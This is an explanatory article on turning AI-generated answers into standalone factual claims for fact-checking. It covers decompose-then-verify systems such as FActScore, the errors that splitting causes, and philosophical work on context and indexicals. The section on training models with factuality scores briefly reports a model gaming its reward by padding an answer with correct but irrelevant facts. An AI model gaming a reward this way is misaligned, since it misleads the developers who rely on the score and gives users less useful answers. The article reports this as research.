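# Making factual claims stand alone for AI grounding and fact-checking

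## What a standalone claim is and why AI systems use them

A standalone claim is a statement that a person can understand and judge true or false without the text it came from. "Mount Everest is the highest mountain above sea level" comes close to being one. "It opened there two years later" is far from standalone, because a reader would have to know what opened, where, and two years after what. Most sentences in ordinary prose fall between these two.

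People who build AI systems want standalone claims because language models, the programs behind chatbots, write long answers that mix correct and incorrect statements, and nobody has a dependable way to check a whole page at once. The usual method, which researchers call decompose-then-verify, is to split the answer into claims, find evidence for each, judge each and combine the verdicts. Splitting an answer into claims also helps with grounding, which means tying what an AI system says to identified sources that support it. For example, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that splits its answer into claims, scores each by how well it matches a document that also matches the user's question, and drops the claims that score too low.

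All of this assumes that a claim still means the same thing once someone has lifted it out of the answer.

### Truth conditions, context and entailment

A statement's truth conditions are how the world must be for the statement to be true. "I was born here" has different truth conditions for every speaker and every place. Context is whatever outside a sentence helps determine what it means: the surrounding text, the speaker, the time, the place and the purpose. According to *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a claim taken from an answer should have the same truth conditions on its own as it had inside the answer.

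One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Three bridges collapsed" entails "At least one bridge collapsed", but the reverse does not hold. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, require that the source text entail every claim extracted from it. When someone later checks the claim, the evidence should also entail it, or come close enough to satisfy a careful reader. These tests are separate because a program can extract a claim faithfully from a false sentence, or extract a false claim from a true one.

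### One sentence, taken apart

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." (The overseas departments are parts of France far from Europe, such as Réunion and Martinique.) Decompose-then-verify would handle this sentence roughly as follows.

1. **Decomposition.** A language model splits the sentence into claims. RefChecker, a system that writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, produces three: France has a population of 64.5 million; that population figure belongs to 2026; that population figure excludes overseas departments.
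2. **Decontextualization.** A model rewrites each piece so that it says on its own what it said in its context, for instance by replacing "it" with a name. Some systems do this in a separate step, some do it while splitting, and some skip it.
3. **Retrieval.** A search engine looks through the web or a fixed collection for passages that bear on each claim.
4. **Verification.** A verifier, which may be a model or a person, decides whether those passages support the claim.
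5. **Combination.** The system turns the separate verdicts into a score, or into a list of errors for someone to fix.

For the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million", the last three steps can lead to the wrong verdict on the original sentence. A sensible search will find *Bilan démographique 2025*, from the French statistical office Insee, which puts the population of France at 69.1 million on 1 January 2026. The verifier compares the two figures and rejects the claim. The original sentence may still be right, because it excluded the overseas departments and the claim does not.

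The original sentence was wrong. Insee divides the 69.1 million into 66.8 million in metropolitan France and 2.3 million in the overseas departments, so the population without the overseas departments is 66.8 million. France's demographic research institute, INED (2026), gives the same three figures. The figure of 64.5 million matches neither total. It equals 66.8 million minus 2.3 million, so the overseas departments may have been subtracted twice, though this could be a coincidence. The error doesn't affect Liu and colleagues' argument, because they use the sentence only to compare ways of splitting it.

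The example still works with the official figure. "As of 2026, France has a population of 66.8 million, excluding overseas departments" is true, but "France has a population of 66.8 million" is false, by 2.3 million people. The source was right, the evidence was good and the verifier compared the numbers correctly, so the error can only have come from shortening the sentence. The result is the same even if we accept the original figure for the sake of argument. A country with 64.5 million people outside its overseas departments must have more than 64.5 million in all, so the full sentence contradicts the shorter one.

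If the figure is left at 64.5 million, the procedure reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The verifier finds a discrepancy of 4.6 million when the actual error is 2.3 million. An editor who trusted that report would wrongly change the number to 69.1 million and leave "excluding overseas departments" next to it.

Some of the lost phrases matter more than others. Insee puts France's population growth over 2025 at 0.25%, so a claim without its year becomes outdated slowly; the figure for January 2020 was 67.4 million. Losing the phrase about the overseas departments makes an immediate difference of 2.3 million people. Even the word "France" needs some context, because Insee's long series of births and deaths leaves out Mayotte, one of the overseas departments, for the years before 2014.

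### FActScore and the systems built on it

The method in its present form goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Splitting text into small units of content was not new. They compare their unit to one that researchers had used since 2004 to evaluate summaries, and they credit several earlier fact-checking projects that broke sentences into parts. What they added was a way to score long answers from language models. They defined an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information (an *atomic claim*, in the wording used here), and scored an answer by a simple fraction:

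score of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over all the prompts it answers. Prompts that it declines to answer do not count.

Data supported checking units smaller than the sentence. Sentences that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A checker who passes or fails whole answers gives zero both to an answer with 66.7% of its pieces supported and to one with 10%. Scoring answers by the percentage of pieces supported distinguishes the two.

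Min and colleagues tested this by asking three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They paid annotators to correct a machine-made list of atomic facts, and had other annotators label each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. ChatGPT scored 58%, though that result is now only of historical interest. The labour cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, in which a model retrieves Wikipedia passages and judges each fact against them. For each system, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. But these scores are averages, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, and Min and colleagues warn that their estimator is less reliable on individual facts.

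The score measures support by a chosen source, here Wikipedia, not truth in general. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind it: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact counts equally, and pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but the France sentence doesn't. The summary at the top of Insee's report gives only the total of 69.1 million, while a later paragraph also gives 66.8 million. A verifier given only the summary will mark "France has a population of 66.8 million" as unsupported, while one given the later paragraph could easily mark it as supported.

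The fraction also depends on how the text is split into claims. Liu and colleagues put the sentence "France is located in Europe" before the one about population. If the population sentence gives the official figure of 66.8 million, both sentences are true. VeriScore, a later system that keeps dates and exclusions inside the claim, would extract two true claims and score the text 100%. RefChecker would extract four claims, and the population claim would fail without its date and exclusions, so the same text would score 75% at best.

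Much of the work since 2023 tries to address this problem. SAFE (2024) extended the method beyond biographies by checking claims through web search, and added a step that replaces vague references with explicit ones. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences as context. Factcheck-GPT, DnDScore and the system in *Molecular Facts* each restore context differently. Two other systems focus mainly on efficiency. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore trains one model to extract and verify claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim.

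The family is still widely used. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs four of its members, including FActScore, on GPT-5.4 to check summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) cites FActScore as a model for its own claim-level error rates. One language model lists the factual claims in an answer, and another checks them in batches of ten with a web browser. OpenAI does not make these claims stand alone, and the checker also receives the original question and the whole answer. The section on factual errors in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often an answer contains any error.

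Developers also use these scores to train models, where flaws in the scores matter more than they do in measurement. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewarded a model for both the share and the number of its claims that were supported. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law, so they added a reward for relevance. But the weakness is general. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that give long answers.

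### What small claims offer and what they cost

Despite these troubles, Gunjal and Durrett name two benefits of splitting text into small claims. First, the search can focus on one point. A query about France's population brings back a population figure, while a query built from a whole paragraph about France brings back pages about France. Second, the checker can tell the writer what to fix, such as a wrong population figure, instead of reporting only that the paragraph is 80% accurate.

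If a claim really does stand alone, its verdict should also hold wherever the claim appears, so a system could store the verdict and reuse it when another text makes the same claim, instead of searching again. Reuse requires a claim to be more self-contained than the other two benefits do, because someone who finds it in a database two years later may have only its words, while someone checking an answer today can still look back at the answer if a claim seems odd.

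However, a short claim fits more situations than its author had in mind. In the France example, this turns a true statement into a false claim. It can also let a false statement pass as true. Gunjal and Durrett discuss a generated text that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If this is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships", a page about someone else with the same name can support the claim.

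Putting all the context back into the claim creates a different problem. A claim that gives Jansson's nationality, sport, date of birth and club clearly identifies her, but few documents about her medals or her football will confirm all of it. And if only the date in the France sentence were wrong, a system that treats the sentence as a single claim would score it zero. Liu and colleagues try to avoid this by storing the date and the exclusion in separate fields beside the claim. Removing details from a claim therefore makes it easier to check but also easier to misread.

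Some missing details do no harm. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. "The court" can only mean the United States Supreme Court. They argue that, for fact-checking, missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict.

That standard is tied to a purpose, and a claim that has enough context for one use may not have enough for another. "France has a population of 66.8 million" is good enough as a search query, because it will lead to the Insee report and both of its figures. It is not good enough for a verdict unless the verifier can also see the sentence it came from. For a permanent store of checked claims, even the full sentence may not be enough, because Insee marks its 2026 estimate as provisional and the official number may change while the stored verdict stays the same.

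## Splitting text into claims and deciding where to stop

Before a system splits a text into claims, it has to decide which sentences contain anything to check. "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore" is advice, so no evidence could show it to be false. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sentences of 500 Chinese answers into facts, opinions, instructions and other sentences, such as rhetorical questions. Facts made up 2,484 of the 2,907 sentences, or 85%. In a sample of Microsoft Copilot's answers, Metropolitansky and Larson found a factual claim in only 63% of sentences.

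Different texts may explain part of that gap, but the distinction is also hard to make. In a first practice round, Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators scored 0.44 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Practice and discussion raised the score to 0.72. One of their hard cases is a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources." It could be advice to companies or a report of what one company did, and a reader can tell which only from the line that introduces the list.

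Other sentences are only partly checkable. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, drops the opinion "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and keeps the two counts. They compared it with earlier systems, running all of them on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. SAFE extracted claims from 93.5% of the sentences that contained nothing to check, while VeriScore extracted nothing from 32% of the sentences that did contain a factual claim. Claimify correctly classified 91.8% of sentences as containing a factual claim or not. SAFE's prompt gave no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so its result probably reflects the prompt more than the model. VeriScore's errors are harder to notice, because a false claim that isn't extracted can't lower the text's score.

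### Sentences, triples or questions

Most systems write each claim as a short sentence, which search engines and verifiers accept and people can read. But a language model writing a new sentence can add information that isn't in the source.

Triples, which RefChecker uses, leave less room for that. A program can compare "France, population, 64.5 million" with "France, population, 69.1 million" and detect that only the last slot differs. But a triple has no slot for a date or an exclusion, so the France claim lost both.

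A program can also try to avoid adding content by using only the words of the original sentence, but the resulting claims can still be unsupported. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested a grammar-based tool of this kind, with a language model to smooth the wording. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of the tool's claims, compared with 94% to 98% when a language model did the splitting.

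A third option is to break a claim into questions. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) have a model ask questions about a claim, answer each from the evidence and then give a verdict, so a reader can see which answer decided the verdict. A question can also leave out the disputed detail, so searching for "What was France's population in 2026?" doesn't favour pages that repeat the wrong number. However, Wanner and colleagues note that older systems for checking summaries generally asked only about noun phrases, so they could miss errors in the verb. Those systems also needed extra steps to write the question, find the answer and compare it with the text.

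### Is there a smallest claim?

Anyone splitting text into claims has to decide how much to put in each one. Zhang and colleagues define an atomic claim as "an indivisible minimal fact" that gives a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. They take this idea from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, as do Wanner and colleagues.

Russell set out his theory of logical atomism in lectures in 1918. In this theory, the simplest facts consist of a thing having a property or several things standing in a relation. An atomic proposition states one such fact, and words like "and", "or" and "if" combine atomic propositions into larger ones. For Russell, a fact was part of the world and could not be false. AI researchers use "atomic fact" for the sentence itself, which is why they can call an atomic fact unsupported.

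Wanner and colleagues combined Russell's idea with one from Donald Davidson, who treated events as things that can have properties. On this analysis, "Hitchcock passed away on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air" becomes roughly:

there is an event e such that e is a death, e is Hitchcock's, e happened on April 29, 1980, and e happened in Bel-Air

Each part is now a property or a relation, so each can become a claim. But the parts all described the same event e, and separate claims don't guarantee that. This is harmless for Hitchcock's death, since he died only once. It matters for "The company opened a factory in Ohio in 2019." If the company opened only two factories, one in Ohio in 2015 and one in Texas in 2019, that sentence is false, but "The company opened a factory in Ohio" and "The company opened a factory in 2019" are both true.

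Russell's theory also fits standalone claims less well than the borrowed definition suggests. One of his own examples of an atomic proposition was "This is white", where "this" names something the speaker is perceiving. That sentence depends heavily on its context, while Zhang and colleagues require an atomic claim to be independent of context. Russell also didn't think that atomic facts were enough to describe the world. "Every member voted yes" does not follow from a list of members who voted yes unless we add that the list is complete. A program that splits the sentence into one claim per member therefore loses the information that no members were left out.

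Russell conceded that analysis might go on forever, though he didn't believe it did. Metropolitansky and Larson think that splitting text into claims for fact-checking has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, but one could go further and extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They therefore don't evaluate whether claims are atomic.

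Their example combines two operations. Dividing the sentence by state loses no information, because the two resulting claims together imply the original. "California exists" is a weaker statement that follows from the original, and any statement implies endlessly many weaker ones. One could therefore stop splitting when the resulting claims no longer imply the original together. Wanner and colleagues also don't count existence as a property.

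Neither rule is enough. When Wanner and colleagues split a longer version of the Hitchcock sentence by hand, they got 15 claims, including that Hitchcock died on the 29th day of a month. Combining that claim with the month and year gives the full date, but nobody would want to search for it on its own. None of the automatic methods they tested split the sentence that finely.

In practice, where people stop splitting depends on their purpose. *PACE* (2026), which looks for hidden conflicts in users' requests, instructs its model to treat "atomic" as meaning one unit of stored knowledge, "not as the shortest possible text fragment". *CREDENCE* (2026) uses grammar. Its checker flags a claim that contains an adverbial clause, or two joined clauses with their own subjects. This rule is easy to automate, but it also flags "if" clauses, which are adverbial. "If the dam fails, the town will flood"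 would not pass as atomic, and splitting it would produce the unconditional claim that the town will flood.

### How many claims the same text yields

To measure how much the choice of splitting method matters, Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and split each biography in several ways. One method used a prompt with eight example sentences, drawn from 21 that they had split by hand in the style of Russell and Davidson. Another used a prompt from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia.

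| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims supported by the original sentence | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Grammar-based tool, reworded by a model | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
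| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

The number of claims more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, yet the average score is the same. The choice of splitting prompt can still change which model scores higher. Alpaca 65B scores 3.9 points higher than InstructGPT with the Russell-style examples, but 0.4 points lower with WiCE's prompt.

Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most claims supported by the original sentence, and their own method does best on this measure. Huang (2025) objects in *DecMetrics* that a program could score highest by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly.

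### Claims that exclude or repeat each other

Huang wants atomic claims to be "independent and distinct". Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had studied with Russell, similarly required in the *Tractatus* (1921) that no elementary proposition follow from or contradict another.

Colours were a problem for Wittgenstein's early view that elementary statements are logically independent of each other. "This point is red" and "This point is blue" look as simple as statements can be, but they can't both be true at the same time. Wittgenstein at first concluded that colour statements were not elementary and that further analysis would reveal a hidden contradiction. He gave up that idea in his 1929 paper "Some Remarks on Logical Form".

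Wittgenstein's argument concerned properties that come in degrees, such as brightness. Suppose we analyse "brightness of two units" as "one unit and one unit". If both mentions refer to the same unit, the repetition adds nothing. If they refer to different units, we should be able to ask which of the two a thing with only one unit has, and that is absurd. So statements that give the same thing different degrees of a property exclude each other, and no analysis removes the exclusion. Wittgenstein concluded that elementary propositions are not all independent.

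Software doesn't need claims to be independent in this sense. Wanner and colleagues mention the colour problem and avoid it by requiring only that the original sentence make each claim. Fact-checking even depends on some claims ruling out others, because no figure could refute another if the two were independent. A population figure of 69.1 million counts against one of 64.5 million because a country can't have two populations at the same date within the same borders.

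Overlap between claims distorts the score because FActScore counts every claim equally. FActScore's prompt split the sentence about Nash's degrees into nine claims, many of which repeat an earlier claim and add a detail. If Nash had never earned the master's degree, five of the nine would be false and the sentence would score 44%. In Wanner and colleagues' handmade list, four of the 12 claims would be false and the sentence would score 67%.

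Huang puts two claims in the same group if either entails the other, and gives a higher score to sets of claims that fall into many groups. The score catches repetition but has no upper limit. For n claims that all differ, it equals the logarithm of n, so splitting Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year would raise it.

*CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, treats claims as independent and gathers evidence for each one separately. This makes each verdict easy to audit, but two incompatible claims could both pass if the system found a different supporting document for each.

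### Quine and the need for other assumptions

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the view that evidence can confirm or refute a statement taken by itself. Decompose-then-verify comes close to relying on the view he attacked.

Quine argued that a hypothesis predicts something only with the help of other assumptions. Suppose a hypothesis H and an assumption A together entail an observation O, and O fails to occur. Then at least one of H and A is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. A scientist can keep H and reject A, for example by concluding that the instrument was faulty.

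The France example has this structure. Insee's total refutes "France has a population of 66.8 million" only if we assume that the claim and the total cover the same territory. That assumption was false, but the verifier had no reason to question it because the claim didn't mention territory.

Quine's argument does not show that checking single claims is hopeless. FActScore measures only whether a chosen source supports a claim, so the verifier doesn't have to check whether the source is right. This settles many of the other assumptions in advance. Quine also later moderated the argument, accepting that evidence usually bears on a sizeable cluster of statements rather than on all of science. The practical question is which claims the cluster must include.

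Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, try to answer this for medicine. Judging a laboratory result may take both the measured value and the normal range, and a diagnosis may rest on several findings that prove little individually. They regrouped 5,755 atomic claims into 2,524 larger units, with a median of two claims in each. They merge three kinds of material:

- lists of features or causes that make sense only as a set
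- causal or conditional chains
- conclusions together with the findings that justify them

They keep claims separate when a fact stands by itself, when the topic changes, or when facts about the same subject don't support a common judgment. Merging other claims into larger units reduced verifier calls by 24% to 73%. Merging everything would be risky because a false claim among true ones can go unnoticed. *CLAIR-Fin* gives the same reason for splitting financial answers.

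*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a compromise. To find evidence, it splits a claim into parts such as who, when and where, but it scores the passages it finds against the whole claim.

### Four ways to split badly

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) identifies four kinds of error in cases where a system judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting it.

- Omitted context: a text stated that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islam. The claims reported the cancellations and deportations without the reason. If France had acted for some other reason, both claims would pass and the text would still be wrong.
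- Ambiguity: a sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't identify the bacterium.
- Over-splitting: an answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, produced the claim "I am an AI language model" and separate claims for each thing the model said it could not do.
- Altered meaning: a text credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The model produced four claims, each stating that one of the men did not found one of the institutions.

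Altered meaning can do the most damage to a score. The text about Marcos and Rizal is false, but all four of its claims are true, so it would score 100%. Huang describes a similar risk, in which a splitter corrects an actor's date of birth and the original error disappears. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This would remove the four claims about the World Bank and the Monetary Fund, but it couldn't restore the reason missing from the claims about the visas, because each of those claims follows from the text.

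Restoring omitted information can also make claims overlap. Hu and colleagues show their model a corrected version in which the claim about the cancellations and the claim about the deportations both include the reason. If the reason is false, the text now loses two points for one mistake.

The errors depend on the kind of claims a prompt is designed to produce. FActScore's prompt, designed to produce small claims, mostly led to over-splitting, while VeriScore's, designed to produce checkable claims, tended to leave out context. GPT-4o did the labelling for this comparison, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern.

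### Fitting claims to the verifier

If logic doesn't fix the size of a claim, developers can choose the size that their verifier handles best. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in a claim. A claim with one piece scores 0, one with two pieces scores 1, and a near-empty claim such as "String exists" (*String* is a poetry collection in their data) scores −1. They found that each verifier had its own best size. One did best with claims that scored 1, which have two pieces of information, so the single-fact claims that FActScore aims for were too small for it.

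They then trained a small program to decide, claim by claim, whether to split again. The program earns a reward when splitting makes the verifier more confident:

reward = average confidence in the new claims − confidence in the claim before splitting

Confidence is the gap between the probabilities the verifier assigns to "true" and "false". It can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and in tests it correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). Accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing ways of splitting.

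A confident verifier can still be wrong, as later tests showed. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran the program on long Copilot answers and got an average of 1.72 claims per answer. The system recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. It may have failed partly because these answers were far longer than the texts on which Lu and colleagues had evaluated it.

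Magomere and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained a model with rewards only for correct formatting and the verifier's success. Its claims became fewer and larger. Results improved on biographies like those in the training data but got worse on general-knowledge questions. So they added a reward for meeting a checklist of good qualities, such as keeping all necessary qualifiers. The resulting model produced 8.1 claims per text on average, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's prompt, and led to better verdicts overall. But it still depended on its verifier, and replacing that verifier with another lowered the quality score (macro-F1) on the Copilot answers from 59 to 19.

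Roy Dipta and colleagues reward each question by its effect on the verdict. They remove one question and its answer, ask a judge model for a new verdict and compare:

| Verdict with the question | Verdict without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | +½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The set receives the score of its worst question, so several good questions can't make up for a misleading one. Originally, the judge rated how relevant each question was, but it gave almost all of them about 0.9.

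This comes close to a practical definition of a useful piece as one whose removal would change the verdict. The definition works less well when a claim contains two separate errors. Either error is enough to refute the claim, so removing the question about one error doesn't change the verdict, and both questions count as redundant even though an editor would need both to correct the claim.

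## The idea of a sentence that means the same in every context

When a program splits a text and produces "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", the obvious repair is to name the bacterium. Repairs like this assume that someone can put into words whatever the context supplied. Philosophers commonly accepted that assumption in the first half of the twentieth century, but most have since given it up. Only some of their reasons for doing so affect fact-checking.

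### Eternal sentences

In 1960 Quine introduced the term "eternal sentence" for a sentence whose truth value "stays fixed through time and from speaker to speaker", as Heck quotes him in *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence*. "The door is open" is not eternal, because its truth depends on which door the speaker means and when they say it. Mathematical sentences are usually eternal, and Quine thought that reports of single events could be too, if they identify the people, places and times objectively instead of relying on first names or words like "now".

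An eternal sentence can be false, and people can change their minds about it. When they do, they say that they were wrong before, not that the sentence used to be true. If Insee corrects its population figure for January 2026, a dated claim that gives the old figure was false from the start.

Quine had two reasons for wanting such sentences. First, we can infer "p" from "p and q" only if "p" keeps its truth value from one line to the next. Second, the longer a text survives, the less its readers know about the circumstances in which it was written, which is also a problem for a database of checked claims.

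### The recipe, applied to one sentence

In 1937, the logician Rudolf Carnap described how to make a sentence mean the same in every context by adding the person, the place and the time. In *Literalism and Contextualism* (2003), the philosopher François Recanati gives a more general method, which replaces each indexical (a word like "I" or "now" whose reference shifts with the context) with a non-indexical expression that refers to the same thing.

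Suppose an engineer, Maria Okafor, stands beside a bridge in Leeds at 10 a.m. on 12 March 2026 and says, "I inspected the bridge here yesterday, and it is closed now."

| Original words | What they depend on | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| I | who is speaking | Maria Okafor |
| the bridge here | where she is standing | the Mill Lane bridge in Leeds |
| yesterday | the day on which she speaks | on 11 March 2026 |
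| it | the earlier part of the sentence | the Mill Lane bridge |
| now | the time at which she speaks | at 10 a.m. on 12 March 2026 |
| the tense of "inspected" and "is" | the time at which she speaks | verbs without tense |

The result is "Maria Okafor inspects the Mill Lane bridge in Leeds on 11 March 2026, and the Mill Lane bridge is closed at 10 a.m. on 12 March 2026." The verbs are meant to have no tense, like "is" in "Two plus two is four". We could also write "inspected" and "was closed", as in ordinary English, if everyone will read the sentence after those dates.

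Most of these replacements look mechanical, but replacing "now" isn't. Okafor might have meant that the bridge was closed at that minute, that day or for the whole spring. Recanati points out that how much time "now" covers, and how much space "here" covers, depends on what the speaker means, so knowing what time she spoke isn't enough. If Okafor meant the whole spring and the rewriter writes "at 10 a.m.", the new claim is weaker than hers and could be true even if the bridge reopened at noon.

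### A word's rule and what it picks out

Why should replacing "I" with a name preserve what someone said, when the two words plainly differ in meaning? David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) contains the standard answer. Kaplan separated the rule that a word carries everywhere, which he called its character, from what the word picks out on a particular occasion, which he called its content:

character of "I": context → the person speaking

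character of "yesterday": context → the day before the day of speaking

Donaldson and Lepore's *Context-Sensitivity* gives the example of two slaves, Spartacus and Antoninus, who both say "I'm Spartacus!" Spartacus says something true and Antoninus says something false. The rule for "I" is the same both times, but the word refers to a different man.

According to Kaplan, the rule for "I" determines who the word refers to but is not part of what the speaker says. His example is "I do not exist". If Kaplan says this, what he says is false, but it would have been true if he had never been born, even in a world with no speakers. If the rule were part of what he said, its truth would require a speaker who did not exist, so it could never be true.

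Someone rewriting a claim has a reason to replace "I" with a name instead of "the speaker", because a description can add a reading that the original lacks. "I could have stayed at home while my deputy gave this speech" makes sense, but "The person giving this speech could have stayed at home while a deputy gave it" can also be read as saying that someone could have both given the speech and stayed at home while a deputy gave it, which is impossible.

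In Kaplan's terms, the recipe replaces words whose content varies with words whose content is the same in every context. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* uses the name "John" as an example of the second kind. On the standard view, the rule for "John" picks out John whoever is speaking.

Quine's definition has a gap because it looks only at whether a sentence's truth value varies. "I am here now" is true almost whenever anyone says it, so its truth value hardly varies, but it says something different each time. The philosopher John Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, describes eternal sentences more strictly, as sentences that express the same proposition (what a sentence says, as opposed to its wording) no matter who uses them or when. Standalone claims have to meet this stricter test, since users would learn nothing from a database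 entry that listed "I am here now" as true.

Kaplan mentions an exception to "I am here now", the answering-machine message "I am not here now", in which "now" means the time when a caller hears the message. A rewriter who replaced "now" with the time of recording would turn a true message into a false claim. A web page that says "The office is now closed" can also leave it unclear whether "now" means the time of writing or the time of reading.

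### Can every statement be rewritten this way?

Recanati calls the general thesis the Eternalization Principle. It holds that for any statement someone can make with a context-sensitive sentence, there is an eternal sentence, in the same language or a suitable extension of it, that makes the same statement in any context. Allowing extensions makes the principle easier to satisfy, because we can invent a new name whenever the language lacks one.

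The philosopher Jerrold Katz defended the thesis as part of a broader principle he called effability. *Relativized propositions* (Recanati, 2002) describes it as the view that a fully explicit sentence can literally express whatever a speaker conveys in context. For Katz, indexicals were a convenience that let people "speak far more concisely". A speaker can say "Thank God, he's gone" instead of saying that the man who just asked the stupid question about the mental and the physical has, thank God, left the room.

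As Recanati notes, the example removes less context dependence than Katz needed. "Just" still depends on the time, and "the room" on the place. John Searle's replacement for "That man is a foreigner" mentions a man "on the speaker's left", so its truth still depends on who is speaking. These examples show only that a speaker can remove some context dependence, which nobody doubts.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a follower of Carnap, guessed in 1954 that more than 90% of the declarative sentences people produce are indexical. He accepted at the time that one could always replace them with non-indexical sentences without losing information, but he later wrote that doing so "poses formidable problems". When John says "I am hungry" at time t, his sentence has the same truth conditions as "John is hungry at time t". But listeners can swap one for the other only if they know that John is speaking and that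 the time is t. Recanati adds that removing every indexical may require facts that the people in the conversation don't have.

Nelson Goodman had already answered an objection of this kind in 1951. We need outside knowledge to see that "Randy is running now" matches a sentence with a date and a time, but we also need it to see that "L'Angleterre" means England, and nobody concludes that "England" is a bad translation.

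Goodman's reply works for truth conditions, but Bar-Hillel's worry still applies in practice to whoever rewrites the sentence. A reader can judge whether John was hungry at t without knowing that John once said so, but whoever wrote the claim had to know it. A language model that receives one paragraph of an undated article can't replace "yesterday" correctly, even if the right eternal sentence exists.

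### The shopper with the torn sack

Other philosophers thought that this kind of rewriting loses something even when the rewriter knows all the facts. Arthur Prior observed in 1959 that "Thank goodness that's over" conveys something that no sentence with a date does. Someone who says it after an exam is relieved that the exam is over now, not merely that it ends on 15 June.

Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) gives the best-known version of the argument. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

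Perry's belief "I am making a mess" explains why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if we add that he believed he was John Perry, which brings "I" back in. A longer description has the same problem. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical here because replacing it destroys the explanation.

His example of two lost campers applies the point to eternal sentences. The campers trust the same guidebook and would mark the same sentences in it as true, but they disagree about where they are. No list of eternal sentences from the book will express their disagreement, so one of them has to say something like "This is Gilmore Lake."

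Perry concluded that we should distinguish what people believe from how they believe it. For example, a professor can hold the same belief, that a meeting starts at noon, before, at and after noon. The professor first believes it as "will begin" and so prepares, then as "is beginning" and so sets off, and then as "has begun" and so apologises.

This matters much less if the aim is only to judge truth. "I am making a mess", said by Perry, and "John Perry is making a mess" are true in exactly the same circumstances. A fact-checker with the shop's camera footage could reach the right verdict from the version with the name, because the sentence doesn't need to prompt the fact-checker to pick up a sack.

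Perry considered the possibility that "I am making a mess", when he says it, expresses a proposition that only he can express. If so, some statements would have no eternal counterpart. He had no decisive argument against such propositions, but he saw no need for them. In his view, anyone can believe what Perry believes about himself, though only Perry can believe it in the first-person way.

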